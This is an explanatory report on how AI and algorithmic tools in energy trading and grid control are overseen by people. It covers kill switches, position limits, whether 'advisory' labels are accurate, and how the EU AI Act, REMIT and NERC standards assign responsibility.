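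When market conditions change, some traders stop the algorithm and trade by hand, while others adjust its settings. The companies ACM interviewed had no fixed list of situations requiring a trader to step in. Traders used their own judgement, looking at signs such as a gap between expected and actual volumes.

Night trading is harder to supervise. Some companies require a trader to watch their algorithms, so they run them only during office hours. Another company lets its algorithms trade overnight under automatic monitoring. Its software estimates a fair market price from fuel costs and expected supply and demand, and checks that trading stays within a band around that price. This requires fewer staff, but a bad supply forecast could cause errors in both the trading algorithm and the software that monitors it.

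The person who benefits from a larger limit shouldn't be the only one who can approve it. ACM later examined companies' documents and reported in *Energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed* that most had given the approval or oversight of algorithms to an independent role. At the others, the division of duties was less clear. Companies also had only limited procedures for developing, testing, approving and monitoring algorithms. As a practical compromise, Nord Pool suggests that the approver set a permitted range for each limit, so that traders can adjust the algorithm within that range during the day without repeating the whole approval process.

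Montel recommends giving people a larger role when markets are under stress. Its *Human vs algorithm decision-making in power trading* (2026) describes trading desks where algorithms work alone in normal conditions, but high volatility or a large model error triggers a human review. This has some logic because extreme events are rare in the data that models learn from. But traders also have little experience of them, and their judgement can be worse than the model's, as in battery trading.

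### Bidding for batteries

A battery owner has to decide when to sell and at what price. Suppose a battery in Texas is full at midnight, when power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, and the price is likely to reach $300 at six in the morning. If the battery can't recharge before then, each megawatt-hour sold at midnight will likely earn $240 less than it would at six. Bidding software forecasts prices in several markets, calculates how much charge would remain under different plans, and prices its offers to account for the value of waiting.

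One such product is SmartBidder, from the US company Ascend Analytics. Tokyo Gas uses Ascend's bidding platform for a 174-megawatt battery in Texas, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Ascend Analytics AI drives Tokyo Gas' 174MW Texas BESS*. In an interview, Energy-Storage.news' *Ascend Analytics on combining AI trading with human insight*, Michael Huisenga, who runs Ascend's bidding business, said the models sometimes miss early-morning price spikes in the Texas winter. A trader who expects a spike can set a charge target so that the battery has enough energy by 6 a.m., and the software works out bids to meet it. The trader can also override the bids directly.

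Huisenga said he would expect algorithms to beat human traders on 95% of days, and that human input "probably" improves the software's results by 5–10%. These claims could both be true, because the other 5% of days come to about 18 a year, and a few large price spikes can bring in a good part of a battery's annual revenue. But Huisenga also said that Ascend had not been able to measure the improvement easily. People adjust the settings for every battery on SmartBidder, so the company has no fully automated batteries to compare them with. Ascend also provides analysts to customers who lack trading staff, so it has a commercial reason to say that both the software and the people are valuable.

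Traders can also lose money by overriding the software, even during stress events, when Montel advises them to intervene. During winter storm Fern, many traders in Texas passed up good day-ahead prices because they expected real-time prices to be higher. Huisenga says the models had correctly predicted higher day-ahead prices on some of the key days, and that the teams that left the software's bids alone earned more.

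Other companies disagree about how much control to give AI. Jürgen Mayerhofer, head of the Austrian trading company Enspired, told S&P Global that true AI turns forecasts into trades without any human decision. He claimed that this typically made customers' power plants and batteries at least 30% more profitable than before, but that comparison doesn't show what a skilled trader would have added to Enspired's software. The head of trading at the US battery developer Spearmint Energy was "a little bit distrustful" of black-box optimisation, according to Energy-Storage.news' *US BESS developer Spearmint Energy sceptical of 'black box' optimisation*.

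Even heavily automated bidding systems need people to adapt them when market rules change. Texas introduced a major reform of its real-time market in December 2025, and Ascend's engineers spent about nine months adapting SmartBidder. They used AI for individual tasks but reviewed and tested the code themselves.

### Limits, exchange checks and kill switches

A pre-trade limit checks an order before it leaves the company. In Nord Pool's example, a trader enters 200 megawatts for a power plant that can produce only 20. The software compares the bid with the plant's capacity and flags it, and the trader corrects it before the auction closes. A company can also set the tool to accept a flagged order if the trader confirms it, which makes the check a review gate. A limit that blocks the order outright gives more protection against a hurried click, but it may stop an unusual order that is correct.

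The check catches a mistake only if the limit is tight enough. Nord Pool also describes a trader who, under stress, enters 300 megawatts instead of 200. If the company can produce 500, a limit based on capacity will not catch this mistake. ACM similarly notes that companies may set limits for algorithms that are too wide to have much effect.

A company has to cap an algorithm's total position as well as the size of each order, because a maximum of 5 megawatt-hours per order doesn't stop a faulty program from buying 5 megawatt-hours a hundred times. Of the 15 companies in ACM's survey that used or were developing algorithms, 14 limited the volume of each order, 14 limited positions, and 10 limited how often an algorithm could place or change orders. Nord Pool suggests building in a maximum ratio of orders to trades, which would also interrupt an improvement loop.

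Exchanges add their own checks. Before the day-ahead auction, Nord Pool's software compares many of the submitted bids with those from previous days and flags large differences. Staff may then phone the company to ask whether the bid is right. If nobody who can answer is available, the auction may go ahead with the abnormal bid, so the company has a chance to object but its approval isn't required.

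Exchange staff can't phone about every order in continuous trading, so the checks there are automatic. ACM found that one trading platform filters out orders whose price or volume is far from current market conditions. Several platforms limit how many orders a company can send within a few seconds, which protects the exchange's computers from the kind of overload that trading bots caused in Spain. Platforms can also use circuit breakers, which pause trading after an extreme price movement. Before connecting an algorithm, platforms usually test whether it communicates correctly with their systems, but they don't check whether its strategy makes sense.

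If these checks fail, a trader can use a kill switch to stop an algorithm's trading at once. Fourteen of the 15 companies in ACM's survey had one. Nord Pool distinguishes it from a suspend function, which stops new activity but leaves existing orders on the market, where other companies can still accept them. Suspending can disrupt the market less, but it is still dangerous if the algorithm has left orders at the wrong price.

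To use a kill switch, a company needs a way to tell which orders came from which algorithm, and staff must be able to reach the switch even when the internet connection fails. Nord Pool advises making one person clearly responsible, since the algorithm can keep trading while colleagues discuss whether to stop it. Requiring a second person's approval can therefore make an emergency stop less safe. Restarting is less urgent, so the company can take time to find the fault and approve the restart.

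Stopping an algorithm can also leave its job unfinished. If it has bought only 12 of the 20 megawatt-hours that a wind farm needs, a trader still has to deal with the other 8.

Some controls don't depend on anyone noticing a fault. With a dead man's switch, the algorithm regularly shows a message and stops trading unless someone confirms it. This ensures that somebody is present, but a trader can click the message without looking at the orders. The 100-10 rule limits a new algorithm to 10% of its intended position during its first 100 hours. An algorithm with a planned limit of 30 megawatt-hours would start with 3, so an error that testing missed would cost less.

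### Do AI agents place trades as well?

An AI agent could read forecasts and market news and prepare an order for a trader to submit. With access to the exchange, it could submit the order itself. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *'AI is a huge accelerator' as energy traders scale execution* that energy trading firms increasingly use AI to improve execution, find available buyers and sellers, and automate trading processes. Market participants called human oversight critical, but oversight could mean approving each trade or watching an algorithm that trades by itself.

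AI in the broader sense already places orders, as it does at Enspired. It is much less clear whether any energy trading firm lets an agent built on a language model do so. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details private. When S&P Global asked several listed European utilities about AI trading in 2023, none would describe what they were doing.

Regulators also have incomplete information about how traders use algorithms. By early 2026, only 671 of the 21,169 companies on the EU's register of energy market participants had declared that they used algorithmic trading, and ACER contrasts this low number with how widely traders use algorithms. From 29 October 2027, the transaction data ACER receives will include an identification code for any algorithm involved. The code will help regulators trace trades to particular programs, but they will still have to ask the company whether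 a person approved the order.

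## Why are AI tools designed to advise, and when is the label accurate?

Suppliers of AI for power plants and control rooms usually call their products advisory, while suppliers of trading software more often advertise that it acts by itself. Neither description is enough to establish what a product can do, because "advisory" may refer to the software as a whole, one of its settings, or the first months of a customer's trial.

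### What suppliers sell as advice

In July 2026, Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for Ovation, its control system for power plants and waterworks. One of them monitors the fixed sequence of steps that starts a steam turbine. If the sequence stalls, the agent identifies the unmet condition and recommends a fix. The announcement describes the agents as "taking action with human approval", whereas Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* calls AI a "decision-support layer" that does not control the process directly. Both descriptions can be true if the operator enters the command or the conventional control system carries out the approved step, but they would be hard to reconcile if the agent itself sent the command once the operator clicked to approve it. In all of these cases the agents count as decision support, because nothing happens without the operator's consent.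 Emerson plans 28 more agents and a tool for customers to build their own, so the label will need checking for each agent.

GE Vernova's datasheet *DART Spread Advisor* (2023) describes a tool that recommends which hours to trade on the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices. The recommendations arrive on a screen, by email or through a direct software connection. If they come by email, a trader has to read them and enter the order. With the software connection, the customer could make the tool part of a trading algorithm, although GE Vernova would still be selling advice.

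The term "signal" can also obscure automatic execution. The forecasting company Dexter Energy produces "curtailment signals" that indicate when solar parks should reduce output. These signals are commands in practice, because a controller from Dexter's partner Eniris adjusts the solar equipment automatically and customers "don't need to manually intervene".

In *The future of power commercialization*, Ragland and Lehto (2026) use the heading "Decision support, not replacement" for a passage about staff at companies that use their firm's energy software. Elsewhere, the article describes AI agents that immediately rebalance output when a generator fails and execute other actions within predefined limits, though most of this is planned for the future. People still make the strategic decisions, such as what to build and how much risk to take, so the heading is accurate for those but not for dispatch.

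Other suppliers openly sell tools that execute decisions. Tesla's *Autobidder* offers battery owners a way to "autonomously monetize" their batteries. The software makes the bids and dispatches the battery, while Tesla's engineers oversee its performance. Volue's *Profit From Every Market Move* advertises a trading platform that has risk controls and an emergency stop and handles 120 million trades a year, or nearly four a second, which is too many for anyone to approve one at a time.

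Customers can choose in a menu whether some conventional grid software advises or executes. After a fault on a local distribution network, a program called FLISR finds the damaged section, isolates it and reconnects the healthy sections through neighbouring lines. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* describes a manual mode, in which an operator must carry out the plan, and an automatic mode, in which the software does. An operator who opens the plan in automatic mode can only view it, according to Oracle's *Executing FLISR in Automatic Mode*.

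"Advisory" can also describe a stage in a tool's deployment. *What is Self-Healing Grid Technology?* (GE Vernova, 2024) describes a utility that first ran self-healing grid software in advisory mode on a few local lines, with operators approving each plan. After the pilot, the utility took six months to extend the software to all of its more than 1,000 lines. The software now issues the commands while operators monitor it. GE Vernova's white papers on AI for grids present this as the normal path, from decision support through a "human-in-the-loop" stage to full automation.

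### Why put a person before the action?

Liability gives suppliers their own reason to design tools that advise. Energy Exemplar's *End User License Terms and Conditions* (2026) cover software for modelling energy markets. They make the customer "solely responsible" for its market submissions and for every decision based on the products, which the company calls "analytical tools". The terms list trading losses among the damages that Energy Exemplar won't pay for, and cap its total liability at 12 months of fees. Under these terms, a customer that paid $200,000 a year and lost $2 million by trading on a bad forecast would normally bear the whole loss, except in cases such as fraud.

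Similar wording is common. The forecasting company enercast (2026) does not warrant "that any particular results may be obtained" from its services. Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* leaves users responsible for checking the AI's output. LevelTen Energy's *LevelTen Legal Disclaimer* goes further and states that the company's materials do not recommend entering into any particular transaction.

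An advisory design helps a supplier argue that the customer made the decision. But suppliers can also disclaim liability in contracts for software that acts, so a disclaimer doesn't prove that liability was the reason for an advisory design. Tesla even guarantees some battery owners a minimum annual revenue if they use its Autobidder software. It can estimate this risk and charge for it because it supplies and maintains the battery and runs the bidding. That would be much harder for an analytics company that can't control what a customer does with its forecast. Whether a court would uphold liability disclaimers is a separate question.

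Customers have other reasons to want a person involved. After a blackout, someone has to explain why a line was open. Marot and colleagues argued in 2020 that only humans could reasonably provide the responsibility, accountability and coordination that running a grid requires. Language models have improved greatly since then, but *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position. It discusses research assistants rather than control room tools, and holds that these assistants should not make grid-operating decisions by themselves.

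A person can be accountable for a system's actions without approving each one. Engineers, for example, are accountable for a protection relay's settings but don't approve each disconnection. Requiring approval can even obscure who is responsible. If an operator has no time to understand a plan before approving it, the operator's name will appear in the log, even though the people who chose the tool and set the deadline had more influence on the result. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name a responsible person, but it justifies requiring that person's approval only if they can judge the action.

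Operators also know things that the software doesn't, but the control room can record some of them. For example, an operator may know from a phone call that a crew is repairing a line that the software shows only as switched off. Reconnecting the line could kill the crew. Oracle's program can exclude any device with a crew on site, and the version at the US utility Alabama Power skips switches tagged for crew work, according to T&D World's *The Life and Impact of FISR and Fault Location at Alabama Power*. The tag still works if a tired operator forgets the call.

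Alabama Power's operators also used to phone the transmission control centre to confirm that a substation had lost power. Since June 2021, the software has checked the voltage and current instead.

This approach depends on accurate records. During the roll-out, Alabama Power staff corrected the recorded connections of 217,306 customer meters and fixed 138 bad sensors. If a crew phones in and nobody enters the tag, only the person who took the call can prevent the mistake.

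Another reason for review is that some mistakes spread or can't be undone. POWER's *No Boots on Deck?* gives the example of an offshore oil field, where one wrong step in a shutdown or restart can mean losing a week of production. On a grid, a bad switching action can start a chain of overloads, and switching the first line back doesn't reverse it.

Waiting can do lasting harm too. In 2021, Alabama Power's software restored customers in an average of 19 seconds when the plan had two switching steps, and 58 seconds when it had six. At a utility using GE Vernova's version, the software reconnected 9,488 customers in less than two minutes during a thunderstorm. Five minutes of operator review would have added another 47,000 customer-minutes without power. So the argument favours review only where a wrong action would do more harm than a late one. Oracle's automatic mode partly separates these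 cases. According to Oracle's *FLISR Automatic Mode with Violations*, it carries out a plan if any expected voltage or loading problems would be no worse than before the fault, and leaves plans that would cause new violations for a person to run.

Models can also fail in conditions that rarely appear in their data. Penn (2025), in a presentation for Dexter Energy, called rare weather a "large tail risk" for companies that trade on forecasts, and listed human involvement as one of three features to address it. Meng and colleagues warn that a language model's fluent answer may violate the laws of electrical circuits. A plan can also pass a calculation of steady power flows and still leave the grid unstable after a disturbance.

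However, people also have little practice with rare conditions, as some Texas traders found during winter storm Fern. Marot and colleagues add that operators who lean on persuasive recommendations may gradually lose their expertise, which would leave them least able to help when the tool fails. Automation can also be useful in an extreme event. Hurricane Zeta cut power to about 433,000 customers in Alabama in October 2020, and Alabama Power's software carried out 84 plans that restored power to 45,991 customers. About 64% of the sections it restored stayed on for the rest of the storm, and the results prompted a discussion about whether to leave the software enabled in large storms. The software calculates from an explicit model of the network, so its record is weak evidence about how a machine-learning model would perform.

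Security is one reason to limit an AI tool to advice. If a tool can only read data, an attacker who takes it over can't use it to open a breaker directly. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US agency wrote with Australian and other partners, lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of AI in industrial control. But an attacker who controls the advice might persuade the operator to open the breaker, and the command would then come from a legitimate account. Read access can also reveal a grid's weak points. Some protections work both for tools that advise and for tools that execute commands. Emerson runs its assistant on a local server inside the customer's security boundary, and a utility could let a tool operate only a dozen named switches.

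### Testing the label

Four questions give a better answer than the product's name:

1. Does the tool hold credentials to act?
2. What happens if nobody responds?
3. Is there time to review?
4. Can the reviewer check against evidence the tool did not supply?

The customer has to ask about credentials for the whole chain of software, because Dexter Energy doesn't need a password for a solar park if another company's controller follows Dexter's signals. If nothing in the chain can act without a person, the tool is decision support.

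If someone can stop a tool's action before it takes effect, the tool counts as decision execution only if it goes ahead when nobody responds. Whether it does can change during a single fault. By default, Oracle's automatic mode acts only if it finds a solution within 15 seconds. If the calculation takes longer, the plan waits for an operator to start it.

Whether there is time to review depends on the type of check as well as the deadline. Two minutes may be enough to scan a dispatch plan for strange values, but not to call a power plant and ask why its reported output looks wrong.

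Independent evidence could be a meter reading, a second weather service or a call to a field crew. The tool's explanation of its own recommendation doesn't count, because it can repeat the original error. A simulator can catch only some errors. It can show that a switching plan would overload another line, but if it uses the tool's wind forecast, it can't show that the forecast is wrong.

Emerson's start-up agent does well on this test, at least in the company's example. The turbine has already stalled, so the operator normally has time to think and can compare the agent's diagnosis with the plant's own readings.

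The table applies the questions to three invented products, all of which a supplier might call advisory.

| | Dashboard | Pre-filled order | Switching with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Shows that a line will overload in two hours | Prepares an order for 20 MWh at up to €90, with a confirm button that lasts ten seconds | Announces a switching action and sends it after five minutes |
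| Credentials to act | No | Yes | Yes |
| If nobody responds | Nothing changes | The order expires | The command goes out |
| Time to review | Two hours, less the time a remedy needs | Ten seconds | Five minutes |
| Independent evidence | Line measurements, a simulator, phone calls | None that the trader can consult in time | A simulator, if the operator is free to use it |
| How it works | Decision support | Formally decision support, but close to execution | Decision execution |

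The pre-filled order meets the definition of decision support because the trader has to click to approve it. In ten seconds, the trader can read the price and volume and notice an order for 2,000 megawatt-hours instead of 20, though a pre-set limit would also catch that error. But suppose it would take 40 seconds to open a second weather forecast and check whether a turbine is back in service. The trader then can't find out whether the company needs the 20 megawatt-hours at all, so the tool has in effect made that decision. Refusing every doubtful order is also risky, because it can leave the company short.

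The click still has some value. If the trader leaves the desk, the buying stops, and a trader who already distrusts the morning's forecast can refuse all the orders based on it. The product is therefore close to execution but not the same as it. Experiments can show how often reviewers catch errors under such conditions, but even a perfectly attentive trader couldn't complete the 40-second check here.

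The tool that acts unless an operator vetoes it counts as execution, but it can leave more room for human judgement than the pre-filled order. An operator who sees the announcement has five minutes to test the action in a simulator and cancel it. A supplier that calls this tool advisory leaves out that the action goes ahead without review when no one is watching.

Whether the label is accurate can depend on the setting, even if the software stays the same. If the tool prepared the same order for the day-ahead auction at ten in the morning and left it open until bidding closed at noon, "advisory" would be accurate, because the trader would have two hours to compare forecasts and call the wind farm.

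## What does the law count as advice, and who is responsible?

None of the main laws on AI and energy trading uses the terms "decision support" or "decision execution". The EU's AI Act classifies a tool mainly by its purpose. Under REMIT, the EU regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets, the test is whether a computer or a person sets the terms of an order. In North America, reliability standards place duties on the organisations that run the grid and on their certified staff. The same tool can therefore count as advice under one set of rules but not another.

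### When is grid AI high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act allows high-risk AI but imposes requirements on the companies that supply it (providers) and the organisations that use it (deployers). Annex III lists the high-risk uses. One is AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply, because a failure there could endanger many people or seriously disrupt their lives.

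The act applies only to software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers a machine-learning tool that only advises, but would normally exclude a protection relay that opens a breaker at a fixed current, even though the relay acts on its own.

In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus revised the definition of a safety component. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

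According to the preamble of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The new definition still leaves hard cases. For example, a supplier may sell a dispatch optimiser purely to cut costs, but a bad dispatch plan can overload lines. Whether the optimiser's failure "would endanger" anyone depends partly on how reliably dispatchers, contingency analysis and relays would catch the error.

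The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that, in the Commission's reading, a grid tool is high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under a separate directive. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same tool falls outside this category when another organisation uses it. A utility doesn't have to tell suppliers whether it has this status. Instead, it can require that any tool it buys meet the high-risk rules.

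The draft guidelines also give examples from the electricity sector. The five in the table all forecast or detect something and leave the response to people.

| AI tool | High-risk in the draft? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns the control centre of an impending outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator takes any action |
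| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to potential harm |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It appears in the list of high-risk examples without a separate explanation |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the information available for a decision |

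The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart. An operator who checks an anomaly on a live grid may well be making a decision about grid stability. The Commission may have meant to separate tools that support critical decisions from tools that inform later improvements, but its wording doesn't make this clear.

The reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, which reproduces the examples, correctly states that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. But the tool can also fail to warn about a real outage, and an operator who relies on the warnings may then look for trouble too late. The Commission considers the tool non-essential because other safety measures remain in place, so the classification depends on whether operators keep using those measures.

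None of the electricity examples is an AI tool that switches lines by itself. Such a tool would probably be high-risk if a critical entity used it. It would fit more easily into the Commission's list of safety functions, which includes controlling or limiting possible physical harm. The draft allows for backup systems that would prevent the harm, so the supplier could argue that a relay would still disconnect an overloaded line before it was damaged. But a faulty tool could also create a new danger, for instance by reconnecting a line while a crew was working on it.

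Software that submits market bids for a battery may act without human approval, but it would usually fall outside the safety category because its purpose is to earn money. An anomaly detector that only informs an operator can therefore be subject to stricter rules under the AI Act than a program that makes thousands of trades a day.

### Is calling a tool advisory enough?

Calling a tool advisory does not exempt it from the high-risk rules. Putting a person in the process, for example by adding an approval step, does not exempt it either, because the European Commission treats human involvement as something the act requires of high-risk systems.

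Article 6(3) of the act does exempt some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III, on the ground that they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
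- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Commission illustrates these conditions with cases such as visa files and school applications, but the conditions can also be applied to a control room. Software that sorts outage reports into fixed categories could meet the first condition, unless it also ranked them by usefulness. A program that points out an error in an operator's finished switching plan could meet the second, but one that proposes a substantially different plan could not. A program that searches last month's decisions for inconsistencies could meet the third.

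The fourth condition matters most for tools that advise. Finding the written procedure for an overloaded line could count as preparation, but recommending that the operator open a particular breaker could not, because the Commission considers that a specific recommendation "plays a decisive role" in the decision. The exemption therefore excludes much decision support, even when a person takes every action.

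McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to have little practical relevance for critical infrastructure. A tool that directly protects the grid already does more than the limited tasks that Article 6(3) covers. Suppliers of advisory grid tools are more likely to argue that their product isn't a safety component at all. It can help their case that the tool only informs people, as it did in the outage-warning example.

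The supplier's wording still matters, because the act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the supplier's instructions, sales materials and technical documents, which have to be consistent. In the European Commission's view, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or product positioning promote them. A company would have a weak case if its contract called the software advisory but its sales video showed the software switching lines.

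Splitting the product into parts doesn't solve this either. Under the draft guidelines, linked components count as one system when their combined purpose is high-risk, and the same applies to AI agents that work together. Suppose one program recommends a switching action and a second program, sold separately, sends it to the breaker. If the supplier configured them to work together, it could not classify the first program on its own as harmless advice.

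### When do these rules apply?

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including those in electricity supply, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, will follow on 2 August 2028, according to the implementation timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

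Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates, so further delays to the standards won't automatically postpone the rules. High-risk systems already on the market or in use when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that first sold an outage-warning tool in 2027 and gave it control of breakers in 2028 could therefore bring it under the act. Public authorities must make their older high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

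The classification guidelines are less settled than the dates. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the July amendment changed the definition of a safety component. It then extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

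### What must the people in charge be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The article specifically mentions the need to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations.

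Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight suited to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it, but does not require a person to approve every action. A tool that switches lines within pre-set limits could comply if operators can follow its actions and intervene in time. The article comes close to requiring approval only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people generally have to verify such an identification separately before anyone acts on it.

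However, an approval button isn't necessarily sufficient. If it is available for only ten seconds, like the one on the pre-filled order, the operator can reject the recommendation but may not have time to interpret it or look for anomalies, both of which Article 14 requires.

The law divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider classifies the system, designs the means of oversight and explains how to use them. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If a control room buys a tool with a good stop button but forbids operators from pressing it without a manager's consent, the main problem is with the deployer.

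A deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a tool that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a utility might buy forecasting software intended only for planning maintenance, then connect it to breakers so that its forecasts trigger switching. The utility would become the provider of the resulting high-risk system in place of the original supplier.

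Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier normally has to give the new provider technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives suppliers another reason, besides contractual liability, to state in writing that their products are only for advice. Contracts and liability law, not the AI Act, determine who pays for the damage after a blackout.

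### When does a trading tool become an algorithm under REMIT?

The revised REMIT defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines at least one of an order's terms, or manages the order after submission, with limited or no human intervention. These terms include whether to place the order, when, at what price and for what quantity. The definition doesn't depend on whether the program uses AI, so a short script with fixed rules can qualify, as can a neural network.

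The definition excludes systems used only to route orders to one or more exchanges, to process orders without determining any of their terms, or to confirm orders and handle completed trades. ACER interprets the routing exclusion narrowly, so a router may choose the exchange but must leave the order unchanged, including its size. For example, software that sends a trader's order for 20 megawatt-hours unchanged to the exchange is routing, but if it divides the order into ten orders of two megawatt-hours each, that is algorithmic trading, even though the trader decided to buy the full amount.

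A signal generator that only suggests a purchase would normally fall outside the definition because the trader still sets the order's terms. A pre-filled order is harder to classify because a regulator might see a few seconds of approval as "limited human intervention". A company can't safely assume that adding a confirm button takes its software outside REMIT.

Article 5a requires a company that engages in algorithmic trading to have effective systems and risk controls. Its trading systems must have enough capacity, and suitable thresholds and limits to prevent erroneous orders and avoid contributing to a disorderly market. The company must also test and monitor its systems properly and have arrangements for dealing with failures, which can include a kill switch.

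These requirements don't include human approval of each order. The law regulates trading algorithms as decision execution and tries to make that execution safer.

The company must also notify ACER and the national regulator where it is registered. The regulator can ask the company to describe its trading strategies, settings, limits and controls. The company must keep these records for five years.

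By early 2026, 671 companies had declared algorithmic trading, about 3% of those on the EU's register. The rest aren't necessarily breaking the rules, since many may never use an algorithm, but ACER warns that failing to notify can itself breach REMIT. Some companies may not realise that software counts as algorithmic trading even if it only divides up a trader's order.

Companies that trade energy derivatives may also have to follow MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. It defines algorithmic trading in a similar way, based on what the computer determines. Replacing fixed rules with a machine-learning model therefore doesn't remove a trading system from supervision, although it may make the system harder to test. On 26 February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator published a briefing to help national authorities supervise algorithmic trading consistently under MiFID II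 (ESMA, 2026).

### Can an honest mistake count as market manipulation?

An erroneous order can breach REMIT's ban on market manipulation even if nobody intended to manipulate the market. The ban covers orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and an order entered with the wrong number can give other traders the same signal as one placed to deceive them.

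Lithuania applied this rule to its own system operator, Litgrid. In September 2022, Litgrid mistakenly offered to sell an exceptionally large amount of electricity for one hour on Nord Pool's intraday market, more than it could supply. The trade left the Lithuanian power system short of electricity. Operators had to activate more balancing energy in the Baltic states, which raised the price of that energy and affected the imbalance price other companies paid.

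In April 2026, more than three and a half years later, the Lithuanian energy regulator NERC (unrelated to the North American organisation with the same abbreviation) fined Litgrid €21,500. It concluded that the order could have misled the market about supply and demand and had produced an artificial price for balancing energy. In setting the fine, it considered that the violation was brief and that Litgrid had informed the market, cooperated with the investigation and taken steps to prevent a repeat.

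In its account, the regulator doesn't say whether a person or a program entered Litgrid's order, which came before the 2024 revision that added Article 5a. The company's basic responsibility is the same either way, because the manipulation ban in Article 5 covers both manual and algorithmic orders. A trading company therefore can't defend an order simply by showing that an employee approved it or that the volume came from a supplier's software.

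The fine was small compared with the €1 million (before a 40% reduction for early payment) that Spain imposed on Enet Energy under the same article in November 2025. A company that makes a mistake may also have to pay for the missing power. Regulators elsewhere are pursuing similar questions, and ACER's list of cases includes a proposed fine against Kinect Energy in Finland.

### Who has the authority to act in North America?

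North American control rooms work under reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which become mandatory in the United States once the federal regulator, FERC, approves them. The standards apply to AI tools mainly through the duties they place on grid organisations and their staff.

The PER-003 standard requires these organisations to fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, which covers the skills needed to run the grid. Software can't hold this certificate, but the standard doesn't require a certified person to approve every action. PJM's automatic generation control, for instance, adjusts power plants every two seconds under staff supervision.

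Another standard, TOP-001, requires transmission operators and the organisations that balance the grid to keep their areas reliable, either by acting themselves or by issuing operating instructions to others. The recipient must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Staff at a solar plant, for instance, can report that there isn't enough sun to follow an instruction. The recipient can therefore use their own knowledge to catch an error that the dispatcher missed.

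NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command from the staff responsible for running the grid in real time, and excludes discussions of possible solutions. By the same logic, an AI tool's suggestion to open a breaker becomes an operating instruction only when the operator orders someone to carry it out. The operator and their organisation can't pass their reliability duties to the supplier by showing that they followed the tool's recommendation.

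The same standard requires organisations to give their operators authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and analysis systems. An operator can therefore refuse to let engineers take an important tool offline during a storm. This authority is also useful for AI tools, because a supplier may want to install an update while the control room is relying on the tool.

On 17 September 2026, New York ordered its utilities to list their AI uses. Such a list can reveal tools that state regulators didn't know about, but a product's name doesn't show how much control it has. Two utilities could both report "AI for outage management" even if one uses it to draft messages to customers and the other lets it reconnect power lines. A useful entry would also state whether the tool can send commands and what happens if nobody responds.

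### A medical test for independent review

US law on medical software comes closer to requiring that a reviewer be able to judge a recommendation. Some software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so it doesn't need the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) permission before sale. To qualify, it must support a professional's decision and must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

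The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains what such a review requires. The software should describe in plain language the information it used, how it reached the recommendation, and the data and studies behind it. It should also disclose important limitations, such as missing patient data. A clinician may not have time to review this material in an urgent situation, which makes it harder for the software to qualify.

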